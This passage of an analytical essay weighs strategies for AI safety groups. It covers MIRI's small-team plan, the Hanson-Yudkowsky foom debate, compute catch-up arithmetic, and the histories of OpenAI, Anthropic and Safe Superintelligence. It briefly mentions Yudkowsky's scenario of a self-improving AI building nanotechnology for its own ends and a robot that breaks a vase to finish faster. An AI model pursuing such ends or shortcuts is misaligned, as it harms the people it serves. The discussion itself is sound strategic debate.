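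Muehlhauser saw "some chance" that MIRI, or an organisation descended from it, would have to try to build most of a Friendly AI if nobody bigger and richer would, though he didn't think this was the most likely way to win. He thought well-funded organisations weren't taking the problem seriously, and he expected a few to change, but slowly. If AGI came surprisingly soon, say within 20 years, the small groups might be the only ones ready. He also valued the research because others could use it, it attracted very able young people, and he thought trying to build something was the best way to learn how hard Friendly AI was compared with AGI.

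Yudkowsky was more committed to building, but in the 2013 transcript from Open Philanthropy he too accepted that the work need not happen "in MIRI's basement". Both men defended the idea that a small project with the right people could win, and that somebody should keep that option open, but neither was relying on MIRI alone.

### Lone geniuses and large projects

Hallquist suspected that people find stories about small teams too convincing. He called this the lone genius bias, a tendency to credit individuals with what large groups did. The philosopher Saul Kripke said that he often met people who believed Einstein had invented the atomic bomb. Einstein supplied an early piece of the theory, but other physicists then had to do a good deal of basic science, and the Manhattan Project needed more than 100,000 people to build the bomb.

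Hallquist also noted that the Nobel committees now share far more prizes than they did in the early 20th century. Even the limit of three winners had come to look too strict. The Higgs boson prize went to two theorists and to none of the many experimenters who had confirmed that the particle existed. Single-author papers had almost disappeared from the sciences. He accepted that research gains more from time than from people, but he doubted that adding people helped as little as Yudkowsky believed. He thought the simplest explanation, that problems get harder, deserved more credit.

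Shared prizes are better evidence of who gets credit than of who was necessary, and Hallquist's story about how evolution produced the bias drew complaints that one can invent such a story for anything. The Manhattan Project is better evidence because its division of work was clear. A fairly small number of physicists had the ideas, while most of the 100,000 workers built and ran the plants that produced the uranium and plutonium. Both groups were necessary. If AGI resembles the bomb in this respect, a small group could supply the ideas but would still need someone to pay for the equivalent of the plants.

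Some kinds of work suit small groups. One reader thought that mathematics depends on lone geniuses more than science does, and Muehlhauser believed that logic, unlike physics, still had many unsolved problems within easy reach. This supports the decision to have a few mathematicians work on the theory of Friendly AI, but gives less reason to think they could also build the AI.

### Hanson's tool company

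Hanson's objection was about how technology improves. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two had argued since 2008. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks an investor for millions of dollars. It plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

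The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a skilled team that did so. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart had recognised the century's most powerful invention early and knew in detail what its tools would look like. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have made much difference, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

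Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools didn't feed back into invention strongly enough. A better mouse does little to help its inventor invent, whereas an AI that improves its own thinking becomes better at making the next improvement. He called this feedback recursivity and thought it explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. The distinction is sound, but it only helps a team that already has an AI capable of improving itself, and until then the team's tools, like Engelbart's, feed back only weakly into invention.

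Hanson also listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A small group would have a better chance if the outcome depended on a few crucial design choices, its rivals learned nothing about those choices, and competitors' resources did not differ greatly. Hanson thought that information leaked much more easily than it had earlier in history, which would make it harder for anyone to get far ahead. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added several, including how much competitors share values, since people who trust one another's aims have less reason to keep secrets.

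Hanson and Yudkowsky took the argument further at Jane Street. Hanson believed that an AI's ability would come mainly from its stock of knowledge and its computing power. In his summary, *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), he cited IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and the finding of Google's Peter Norvig that masses of data beat elegant theories. He gave only a little of the credit to new architecture, meaning the basic design of the system. He therefore found it very unlikely that one team's design would take an AI "from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks". Yudkowsky answered that he expected a mind to depend mostly on a few major systems rather than thousands of separate pieces, much as the body has one large heart instead of a hundred little ones.

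*Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* reports that the audience voted 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky before the debate and 33 to 32 for Hanson afterwards, with more people undecided at the end. One reader there objected that Hanson's argument doesn't cover a state that has a large share of the world's researchers and is good at keeping secrets. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States, and four years would be a very long time in an intelligence explosion. That is a good reason to worry about a single project taking a decisive lead, but the American project had a superpower's budget.

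### How much talent a credible team would need

Carl Shulman, who worked with the institute and contributed to the 2008 debate, was optimistic about finding a competent team. He thought that with abundant funding the institute could recruit people with doctorates from the best programmes or one-in-100,000 results in mathematics contests, largely from those it already knew. He was less confident that it could assemble a large share of all the talent then working on AGI. For comparison, the Manhattan Project had 21 people who had won or would win Nobel Prizes. AI attracted a much smaller share of the world's best scientists at the time, so a small team could stand out more easily, but he thought much remained to be done.

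That comparison has since become much less favourable to a small team. Such a team stood out when few able people worked on AGI, but the large developers now employ thousands of them. MIRI could no longer expect to win by recruiting in a field that others ignored. Paul Christiano, who had taken part in its workshops, later worked at OpenAI.

Shulman's questioner worried instead that a team good enough to build a Friendly AI might also be good enough to build a disastrous one by mistake. After decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to rest on the wrong definition of security. A proof that an AI is friendly would probably be harder to get right. Shulman replied that judgement and motives mattered more than talent, and that the point of a small team was to have people who would abandon a design they couldn't show to be safe. If they abandoned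 it, a less careful project could finish first.

### Ideas and computing power since 2013

The history of AI since the debate offers some support for Yudkowsky's belief in insight. In 2017 eight researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading language models. He had in mind this kind of advance by a handful of people. But most of them worked at Google, one of the world's richest companies, and everyone could read the result. The largest gains then went to developers who trained transformers on far more data with far more computing power.

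The large developers did roughly what Muehlhauser described as Kludge AI, using general learning algorithms and a great deal of computing power. He was wrong mainly about how long they would need to get this far. Hanson was right that knowledge and computing power would matter enormously and that ideas would leak, but less right about how finely the work would be divided. One general model now writes code, translates and answers medical questions, and only a few companies train the best models.

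In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI on its way to superintelligence becomes able to predict the structure of proteins and uses this to build nanotechnology. DeepMind's small team has since largely solved structure prediction with a specialised system. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he was writing about a general AI that could use the result for its own ends. But it does show that a few people with a large company's computers could solve the problem without coming near an intelligence explosion.

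Someone could still find a method that needs far less computing power. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence is physically possible on a tiny fraction of the power a data centre uses. The companies' success with large amounts of computing doesn't prove that such amounts are necessary. But a small group would have to find the method before the companies, which are also looking for it.

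### The catch-up sum

How good the method would have to be depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer can get from a given amount of computing power. This efficiency rises as methods improve, so a group with a fixed budget can train a better model each year.

Suppose that the leader spends R times as much on computing as the group, and that public methods become g times as efficient each year. After t years the group's budget is worth g^t times as much as now. It matches the leader's present level when g^t = R, which gives:

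t = ln R / ln g

The table shows the result in years for three budget gaps. The 2026 gap between MIRI and Anthropic is about 2,500, and the gap for the largest new grant to a technical nonprofit is about 125.

| Budget gap (R) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 2,500 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 2.8 |

These times are shorter than the size of the gaps might suggest. Even at the slowest of the three rates, a group with a thousandth of the leader's budget could have today's best model in about six years. Falling hardware prices would shorten the wait further. But these estimates hold only if the group spends its whole budget on computing and new methods help small training runs as much as large ones. If some methods help only large runs, the group will wait longer.

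By then the leader will have advanced too. It can use the same public methods, so even if it never raises its spending, it will still have R times as much effective computing power as the group. If it triples its spending each year while efficiency also triples, a 1,000-fold gap will have grown to a million-fold by the time the group reaches the level it was aiming for.

To lead, the group needs a private advantage in method of about R. If R is 1,000, ten secret insights that each halved the computing required would be enough, since two to the tenth power is 1,024. Yudkowsky also guessed that ten insights were missing, but he was counting those needed for AI to work at all. If rivals found three of the group's ten on their own, the advantage would drop to 128. At a public rate of g = 3, a thousandfold advantage equals more than six years of progress by the entire field, which the group would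 have to make alone and in secret.

A threefold annual gain is close to the best-known estimate. Ho and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). At that rate, a group with a thousandth of the budget would be five years behind. On these figures, sixfold looks optimistic, and sixteenfold would require the computing power needed to halve every three months.

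Measuring how soon a cheap model matches an older, expensive one can give higher rates. Part of that speed comes from training small models on the answers of large ones. Such copying helps a group catch up, but it requires a model that already exists. Even if g were 16, the group would still need the same private advantage to take the lead.

### Cheap models from DeepSeek and others

Many people thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that the gap in money no longer mattered. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million in rented computing. That is less than MIRI spends in a year, and V3 was competitive with much more expensive models.

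But the figure left out earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek used to choose its design. The company also had a wealthy hedge fund behind it and a large stock of chips. Amodei argued that V3 was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost was about in line with the general trend in efficiency. He estimated that DeepSeek's total spending was not far from that of American AI companies. As a competitor who wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China, he had reasons to play down the achievement, but DeepSeek said in its own report that the figure left out earlier research.

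Meta's Llama 3 70B is a similar case. It roughly matched the early version of GPT-4 about a year after GPT-4 came out, with a final training run that probably cost on the order of $10 million. But Meta could afford to run many experiments first. Researchers at large developers find out which ideas work by trying them at scale, and an outsider with enough money for one final run couldn't pay for all those earlier attempts.

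These models fit the catch-up calculation well, because they show that a follower can reach a recent level of capability for far less than the leader spent. A counterexample would be a group with a few million dollars in total building a model better than any the large developers had, including unreleased ones. Neither DeepSeek nor Meta comes close to that description.

A small group may still have good reasons to train a cheap model, such as to study how it works. But a model a few years behind the most advanced ones doesn't determine how the first very capable system turns out.

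### The proposal to raise a few billion dollars

If a few million dollars isn't enough, a group could try to raise far more. *Why don't we just, like, try and build safe AGI?*, a short LessWrong post from 2022, proposed that the effective altruism community, whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers, collect "a few billion dollars". The money would fund an organisation that gathered the smartest people in one place to build safe AGI before OpenAI or DeepMind built any AGI. The organisation would have no other aim and take no other money. The post argued that neither company put safety first and that outside safety research seemed unlikely to reach them.

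The first reply was a blunt question: "Why don't you, personally, make this happen?" It is a useful question because such a project needs a founder who can attract both researchers and money. Another reply cited OpenAI's charter and the safety research already under way at both companies. Staff there also had close social ties to the post's readers, so work done elsewhere could plausibly reach them. A further reply expressed doubt that any organisation with a billion dollars could have only one aim. When that much money and that many people are involved, the people's own interests start to affect what the organisation does.

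The last of these objections is the hardest to overcome, because a group that raised the money would begin to resemble the companies it meant to beat. The $3 billion figure also dates quickly. At Anthropic's rate of spending in late 2026, it would pay for less than two months of the company's computing and infrastructure. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, adopted nearly the same single aim, but it raised billions from investors.

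### When AI systems do the research

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their own models were doing a growing share of their AI research. This seems to help a small organisation. Thirty people who each direct a set of AI agents can write more code and run more experiments than thirty people could in 2013. If the agents do the routine work, choosing what to work on matters more, and a small group with unusually good judgement might gain more than a large one.

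However, the companies can run many more agents. As agents take over research, the number of researchers an organisation can put on a problem depends less on whom it can hire and more on how much computing it can buy. Small groups were nearly competitive only in safety staff, where the companies' lead of about four to one could grow towards their lead in computing budgets.

A small group also has to rent its AI agents from the companies it wants to beat. Those companies can use their newest models internally before selling them, and they can set the price or withdraw access. The group would need good judgement to make up for all of this, and the companies are trying to automate judgement too.

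Yudkowsky expected AI to start improving itself in a project small enough to fit in a basement. If AI has begun to improve itself, it has done so at the large developers, and his argument that a small lead can become decisive now favours them.

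## The case for growing into a large developer

If the decisive work on AI happens inside the large developers, a small group can try to become one of them. Karnofsky suggested a milder version of this to the institute's staff in 2011. OpenAI (from 2015), Anthropic (from 2021) and Safe Superintelligence (from 2024) later went much further, each giving safety as a main reason.

### Careful people at the front

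In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in an email that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection that draws on a later lawsuit between the two men.

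Anthropic gives much the same reason for its own existence. Its constitution for Claude describes the company as making "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that position to others. Amodei defended the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on.

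Anthropic's next reason was research. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then learns from the revisions. A model too weak to judge its own answers can't do this. Researchers who wanted to study such methods in 2021 needed a very capable model, and the surest way to get one with full access to its workings was to train it.

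A successful company can also set an example for its rivals, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". If a developer sells well while taking visible precautions, its rivals find it harder to claim that precautions cost too much, and their staff and customers may start asking for the same ones. Governments are also more likely to listen to the developer's executives than to the director of a thirty-person nonprofit.

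These reasons require different amounts of growth. To do safety research, a developer needs a model close to the best, but it doesn't have to lead. To set an example, it needs customers and a reputation. Only the first argument, about who is ahead when AI becomes decisive, requires a developer to stay level with or ahead of every competitor, and that is by far the most expensive of the three.

A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a late-2025 LessWrong post about whether to stop the race or try to make it go well, described a more ambitious version, in which someone might prefer to race first. Careful developers would build AI frightening enough to demonstrate, use the demonstrations to rally world leaders, and then use their lead to work on safety. This plan requires a lead, but Anthropic and OpenAI have been "neck-and-neck competitors", in WGCU's words, since 2023. A company that is a month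 or two ahead can take only that much extra time for safety, unless its rivals agree to slow down too.

### OpenAI

Altman, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk objected that this would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. According to Fortune (2024), which reported on emails OpenAI released, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, for a total of around $135 million, or roughly a seventh of the announced sum.

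Early in 2017 OpenAI's founders tried to calculate how much computing an AGI might require. OpenAI later wrote that they concluded they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than any of them thought a nonprofit could raise. They agreed to create a for-profit company but fell out over who would control it. According to OpenAI's timeline of the dispute, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. The others refused because they thought one person's control of the technology would contradict the mission. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was certain to fail unless it merged into his car company, Tesla, and in February he resigned as co-chair.

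On 26 December 2018, Musk wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%". He added that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately.

OpenAI released these emails while Musk was suing it, and it chose ones that made him look inconsistent. That bias matters little here, because both sides had tried to build AGI in a nonprofit and no longer believed that donations could pay for it.

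In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. But in an October 2020 message published by Internal Tech Emails, Altman wrote that there was no way OpenAI could "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars".

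Two years later OpenAI did get ahead of Google with the public. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 with a staff of a few hundred, and Google, whose own researchers had invented the transformer, spent the following year catching up. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that a smaller organisation can beat a much larger one. But OpenAI had help from another very large company, Microsoft, which had by then provided about $3 billion and built the machines OpenAI trained its models on.

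OpenAI removed its cap on profit in October 2025 because it needed more capital. At the same time, it converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. After the conversion, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, though later share sales will have changed these percentages. The foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors, which gives it more power than its stake alone would.

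Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of "stealing a charity". He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 conversion. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk had to show harm after a cut-off date between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* notes that the jury did not find that OpenAI had acted lawfully. Musk said he would appeal.

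Other nonprofits can therefore learn little from the verdict about whether they may take the same route. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had a more direct say, let the conversion go ahead in 2025 after OpenAI accepted conditions on safety and on the foundation's powers.

By autumn 2026, according to a source quoted in The Paypers, OpenAI was telling investors that its annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) had reached $50 billion. It was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI, which its founders created as a nonprofit counterweight to Google, has become the same kind of company, with a foundation as one of its largest shareholders.

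### Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021 because they did not think OpenAI was on course to develop AI safely. Their first funding round, in May of that year, raised $124 million, close to the total OpenAI had received in donations. Jaan Tallinn, a longtime MIRI donor, led the round.

In 2022 the Amodeis described Anthropic as a "focused research bet" by a tightly knit team. Dario Amodei said it should build models close to the state of the art, because nobody could study the newest safety problems without them. But he said it should not race ahead, build bigger models than other organisations, or add to the excitement about giant models.

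At first Anthropic acted accordingly. It had trained a first version of Claude by spring 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude early in 2023, when it judged that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to release the first popular chatbot.

The restraint ended in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and published test results that put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model. Sales grew faster than almost anyone had expected. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for 2024 and 2025, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) covers the latest quarter and the listing. Business Standard's *Anthropic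 taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) gives the valuation for late 2025, which followed new investments by Microsoft and Nvidia.

| Period | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | About $18 billion, early in the year |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | About $350 billion, in November |
| January to September 2026 | $33.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion at the November listing, counting stock options |

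Most of this growth came from sales to businesses, particularly of Claude Code, an agent that writes software. Customers now pay for research that no donor could have afforded. Anthropic had 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion, nearly twice what it spent on computing and infrastructure. A year earlier, its revenue covered only about half of these costs.

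Anthropic tried to protect its purpose as it grew. It too is a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and have the right to choose some of its directors. Goel explains in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* that the seven founders hold about a tenth of the company but keep just over half of the votes after the listing. Outside shareholders therefore can't outvote them. These arrangements let Anthropic's leaders put safety before profit if they want to.

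They offer less protection against creditors. One equipment lease commits Anthropic to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. The annual rent of about $25 billion is more than five times the company's 2025 revenue. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it would have to meet many such obligations even if demand fell short. The founders could vote to withdraw a profitable but worrying model, but the company would still owe the rent.

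Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is one of the rivals for which Anthropic wants to set standards, also invested in the private share sale that accompanied the listing.

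Anthropic caught up with much larger firms within five years, which many people would have thought impossible for seven founders with $124 million. But by then it had thousands of employees and tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Its founders also began with rare experience, since several had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and investors knew it. A nonprofit whose staff prove theorems or write policy papers could not expect investors to treat it the same way.

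### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and co-led its Superalignment team. In June 2024, a month after leaving, he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company said it would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It planned to release nothing before then, so that customers and quarterly results would not distract its small staff.

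Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the closest thing to a current test of Yudkowsky's small team. It had about 20 employees in early 2025, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. SSI discouraged them from naming the company on LinkedIn, and job candidates had to put their phones in a box that blocks radio signals. Yudkowsky had planned on similar secrecy. Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's.

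The difference is money. SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of about $30 billion. In July 2026 Nvidia invested a sum that the two companies called "substantial" but did not disclose. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's figure of $5 billion, which would bring the total to $8 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. By the higher figure, SSI has raised a thousand times MIRI's budget for 2026, for a staff of little more than 50. Yet $8 billion would cover less than five months of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure.

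If SSI spent all $8 billion on computing over three years, it would have about $2.7 billion a year against Anthropic's $20 billion, which is 7.5 times as much. SSI could close that gap with three private insights that each halved the computing required. That is a far less daunting target than the eleven or so that MIRI would need to close its 2,500-fold gap.

Sutskever thinks even this overstates the gap. He argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the large companies use much of their computing to serve customers and split the rest among many projects, so the gap in computing for research is smaller than the gap in total computing. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research. In his view, today's models generalise much worse than people do, and more data and computing won't fix that.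 If he is right, it makes sense for a company to spend its money looking for a new method.

Outsiders can't yet check SSI's work. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, noted in August that SSI had published no research in its first two years. It also cited signs that a first model was coming. One investor had said on a podcast that SSI planned a release that month, and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in SSI, said he had tried an unnamed model that would be the year's most important. Investors have an obvious interest in making such claims. SSI appears not to have released a model by late November.

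SSI has also drifted towards the companies it set out to differ from. Globes reported that investors were pressing it for a product. Gross left in 2025 to work on AI at Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy SSI. Sutskever told Patel that the company might not go straight to superintelligence, partly because he had come to see value in letting people encounter powerful AI before it is finished. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Nvidia deal is meant to multiply SSI's computing power by ten within 12 months, which suggests that SSI needs more than insight.

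SSI has not yet beaten the large developers or become one. If it releases a better model than theirs, trained for a fraction of the cost, the case for small teams will look much stronger than it has since 2013. But SSI has several billion dollars for about 50 people, so its success would be weak evidence that a small team without that much money could do the same.

### One more competitor in the race

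Critics of this strategy think each careful new developer makes the problem worse. It adds competition, which pushes everyone to move faster, and it helps create the systems it fears sooner than they would otherwise arrive. It also comes to depend on customers and investors who are paying for something other than caution.

A small calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is *a* if a careless developer leads and *b* if a careful one does. A new careful company raises the chance that the leader is careful by *p*, but the faster race adds *d* to the risk whoever leads. Founding the company then lowers the total risk only if:

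p × (a − b) > d

With invented figures of 30% for *a* (the risk if a careless developer leads), 20% for *b* (the risk if the careful company leads) and 25% for *p* (the chance that the careful company leads), the company's presence lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. It does harm overall if the faster race adds more risk than that. If its example also makes the careless developers a little safer, cutting their risk from 30% to 28%, the benefit rises to four points. But if commercial pressure makes the careful company behave like the others by the time it leads, *b* rises to equal *a*, and only the added risk from the faster race remains.

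The record since 2015 suggests that *d* is not small. Altman wanted a counterweight to Google, and within a decade people who left OpenAI had founded several competitors. Musk started xAI in 2023. Sutskever started SSI, and OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion. Each departure put another experienced team in the race, and the founders of Anthropic and SSI left partly out of concern for safety. According to Singh, who cites figures from The Economist, 29 new research laboratories of this kind opened within two years and together raised $23 billion.

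Nobody knows how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of any one company. Google had capable chatbots in-house before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and might have released one a year or two after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI probably did more to speed up the race than Anthropic, because ChatGPT attracted much of the investment that followed. Anthropic entered a race already under way, but it is now one of the two companies setting the pace, and it is using Claude to develop the next Claude. In its amended prospectus, quoted in thezvi's *AI #193*, the company warned investors that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

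The companies' main reply is that others would have built these systems anyway, so *d* is close to zero. Altman assumed this in 2015, and Amodei argued for it in January 2026. The claim is hard to test, and it becomes truer each time somebody acts on it, because another well-funded competitor makes it less realistic for the others to stop. Anthropic used a similar argument in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development on its own, saying that holding back alone would cede ground to less responsible developers. A company can use this argument to justify matching almost anything a rival does, and one that always accepts it gives up much of the difference between *a* and *b*.

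In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise would turn a competitor into an ally when racing is most dangerous. But OpenAI has never acted on it, and would itself decide whether a rival was careful enough to qualify.

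Anthropic can point to its influence on other developers. It published its first safety policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within eight months. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower development and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, and by late autumn it had announced that it would allow "at least some form of embedded evaluators", according to thezvi's *AI #197*. The head of a nonprofit who wrote the same essay could not have made the offer that OpenAI felt obliged to match.

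The essay also weakens Amodei's argument in January that powerful AI was inevitable and that substantially slowing it was untenable. If the leading companies can slow down together, powerful AI was not bound to arrive at full speed, and the people who urged restraint earlier had a point. Amodei could answer that only a company in the lead can get its rivals to listen. But he published the essay while Anthropic was preparing its record listing, and its promise to slow down would be more credible if it had already turned down revenue to keep it.

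Some critics doubt the founders' honesty as well as their reasoning. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* called Amodei one of the people most responsible for the race that Anthropic now cites as its excuse, and accused him of lying or being grossly negligent about whether Anthropic would push the frontier. Amodei did lead much of the work on large language models at OpenAI before he left. His 2022 remarks, however, described what Anthropic should do and were not a binding promise. The company also had a plausible reason to change course once ChatGPT had started the race without it. Still, the episode shows that outsiders can't rely much on such assurances, since anyone who invested or took a job in 2022 because they expected Anthropic not to build the biggest models had no way to hold it to that.

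The post itself offers a gentler explanation. It describes a spectrum from people who sincerely want to make the race go well to people who want status and have persuaded themselves that they would be the safest ones to win. It warns that the first group may absorb the second group's views because they work side by side. A commenter added other motives, including wealth and wanting some control over large events. None of this proves that a particular founder is wrong. But the belief that careful people should be in front is convenient for anyone who wants to be in front, which is a reason to ask for evidence beyond the founders' own confidence.

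Any assessment of the strategy should count the groups that tried it and stayed small, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Conjecture, an alignment start-up that opened in London in 2022, has worked on a design meant to keep AI systems within limits that people can understand. It has never been nearly large enough to set norms for Google. Fewer than 35% of the 29 new laboratories had released anything commercial. A donor who backs the next careful developer will probably be funding a group that stays small rather than another Anthropic.

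Both sides of the inequality are now smaller for a group that is just starting. A thirtieth laboratory adds little to the speed of the race, and its chance of leading is far below one in four. If that chance were one in a hundred, its presence would be worth a tenth of a percentage point, using the same invented figures. The group would have to spend billions of dollars to find out whether it could lead, as SSI's investors are doing, and its founders would have to spend years on fundraising and products before they had any influence over how the leading systems turn out.

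## The case for persuading and equipping the large developers

A small group can avoid years of fundraising by trying to influence the companies that already exist. If Google or OpenAI is going to build advanced AI whatever anyone else does, it matters what their researchers believe and which safety methods they know about. A group with a few million dollars can affect both. Karnofsky proposed an early version of this approach at the October 2013 meeting, when many of the people he wanted to reach still worked at universities.

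### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky wanted MIRI to convince machine learning researchers that the danger was real, and to persuade them to be careful and work on the problem themselves. He thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky's team, and said in the transcript from Open Philanthropy that it had to become a field like string theory, with a large, decentralised community of brilliant academics.

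He believed these academics lacked only one important trait, cause neutrality, which means choosing a problem by how much it matters. If someone could get them to work on Friendly AI for any reason, he expected them to be good at it. Yudkowsky thought they also lacked about five other things, including the habit of attacking their own ideas. He said that people in computer security who invent a scheme immediately try to break it, but people who proposed designs for Friendly AI almost never tried to break their own.

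Steinhardt answered that his adviser was always telling him off for not criticising his own ideas enough. Karnofsky added that a field can have this skill even when its members don't. Steinhardt also thought it unfair to judge newcomers by the proposals they made in their first hundred hours. Steinhardt and Karnofsky had the stronger argument, because Yudkowsky's evidence came largely from people who had thought about the subject only briefly.

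The participants also disagreed about how to present the work. Amodei thought that MIRI should explain in ordinary English what the problem was and why it mattered, and that researchers would do the rest. MIRI (2014) lists Steinhardt as agreeing with him. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before anyone else would take it on. Steinhardt conceded that solving that much first would attract more people, since MIRI would be handing them a nearly finished paper.

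In January 2014 Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that cultural distance was perhaps a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the arguments. According to MIRI's (2014) paraphrase, Steinhardt would start with the harm that badly engineered systems cause and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems, then ask how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar, but said the approach didn't excite everyone.

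Amodei and Steinhardt later tried it themselves. In 2016, with Christiano and researchers at Google and OpenAI, they published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It explained five problems in plain English, with examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to finish faster. Other researchers have since cited it thousands of times. Amodei was evidently right about how to interest machine learning researchers, although their interest doesn't show that they have made progress on the superhuman systems Yudkowsky was worried about.

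### Yudkowsky's doubts

Yudkowsky returned to Szilard and Einstein's letter three months later, in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014). He called Szilard a lone genius who saw the danger coming, and suspected that society had since become worse at responding to such warnings.

Karnofsky disagreed. He thought a richer society had many more institutions, and many more people with the money and freedom to think about strange dangers. Yudkowsky said he would expect the same in theory but wanted to see evidence.

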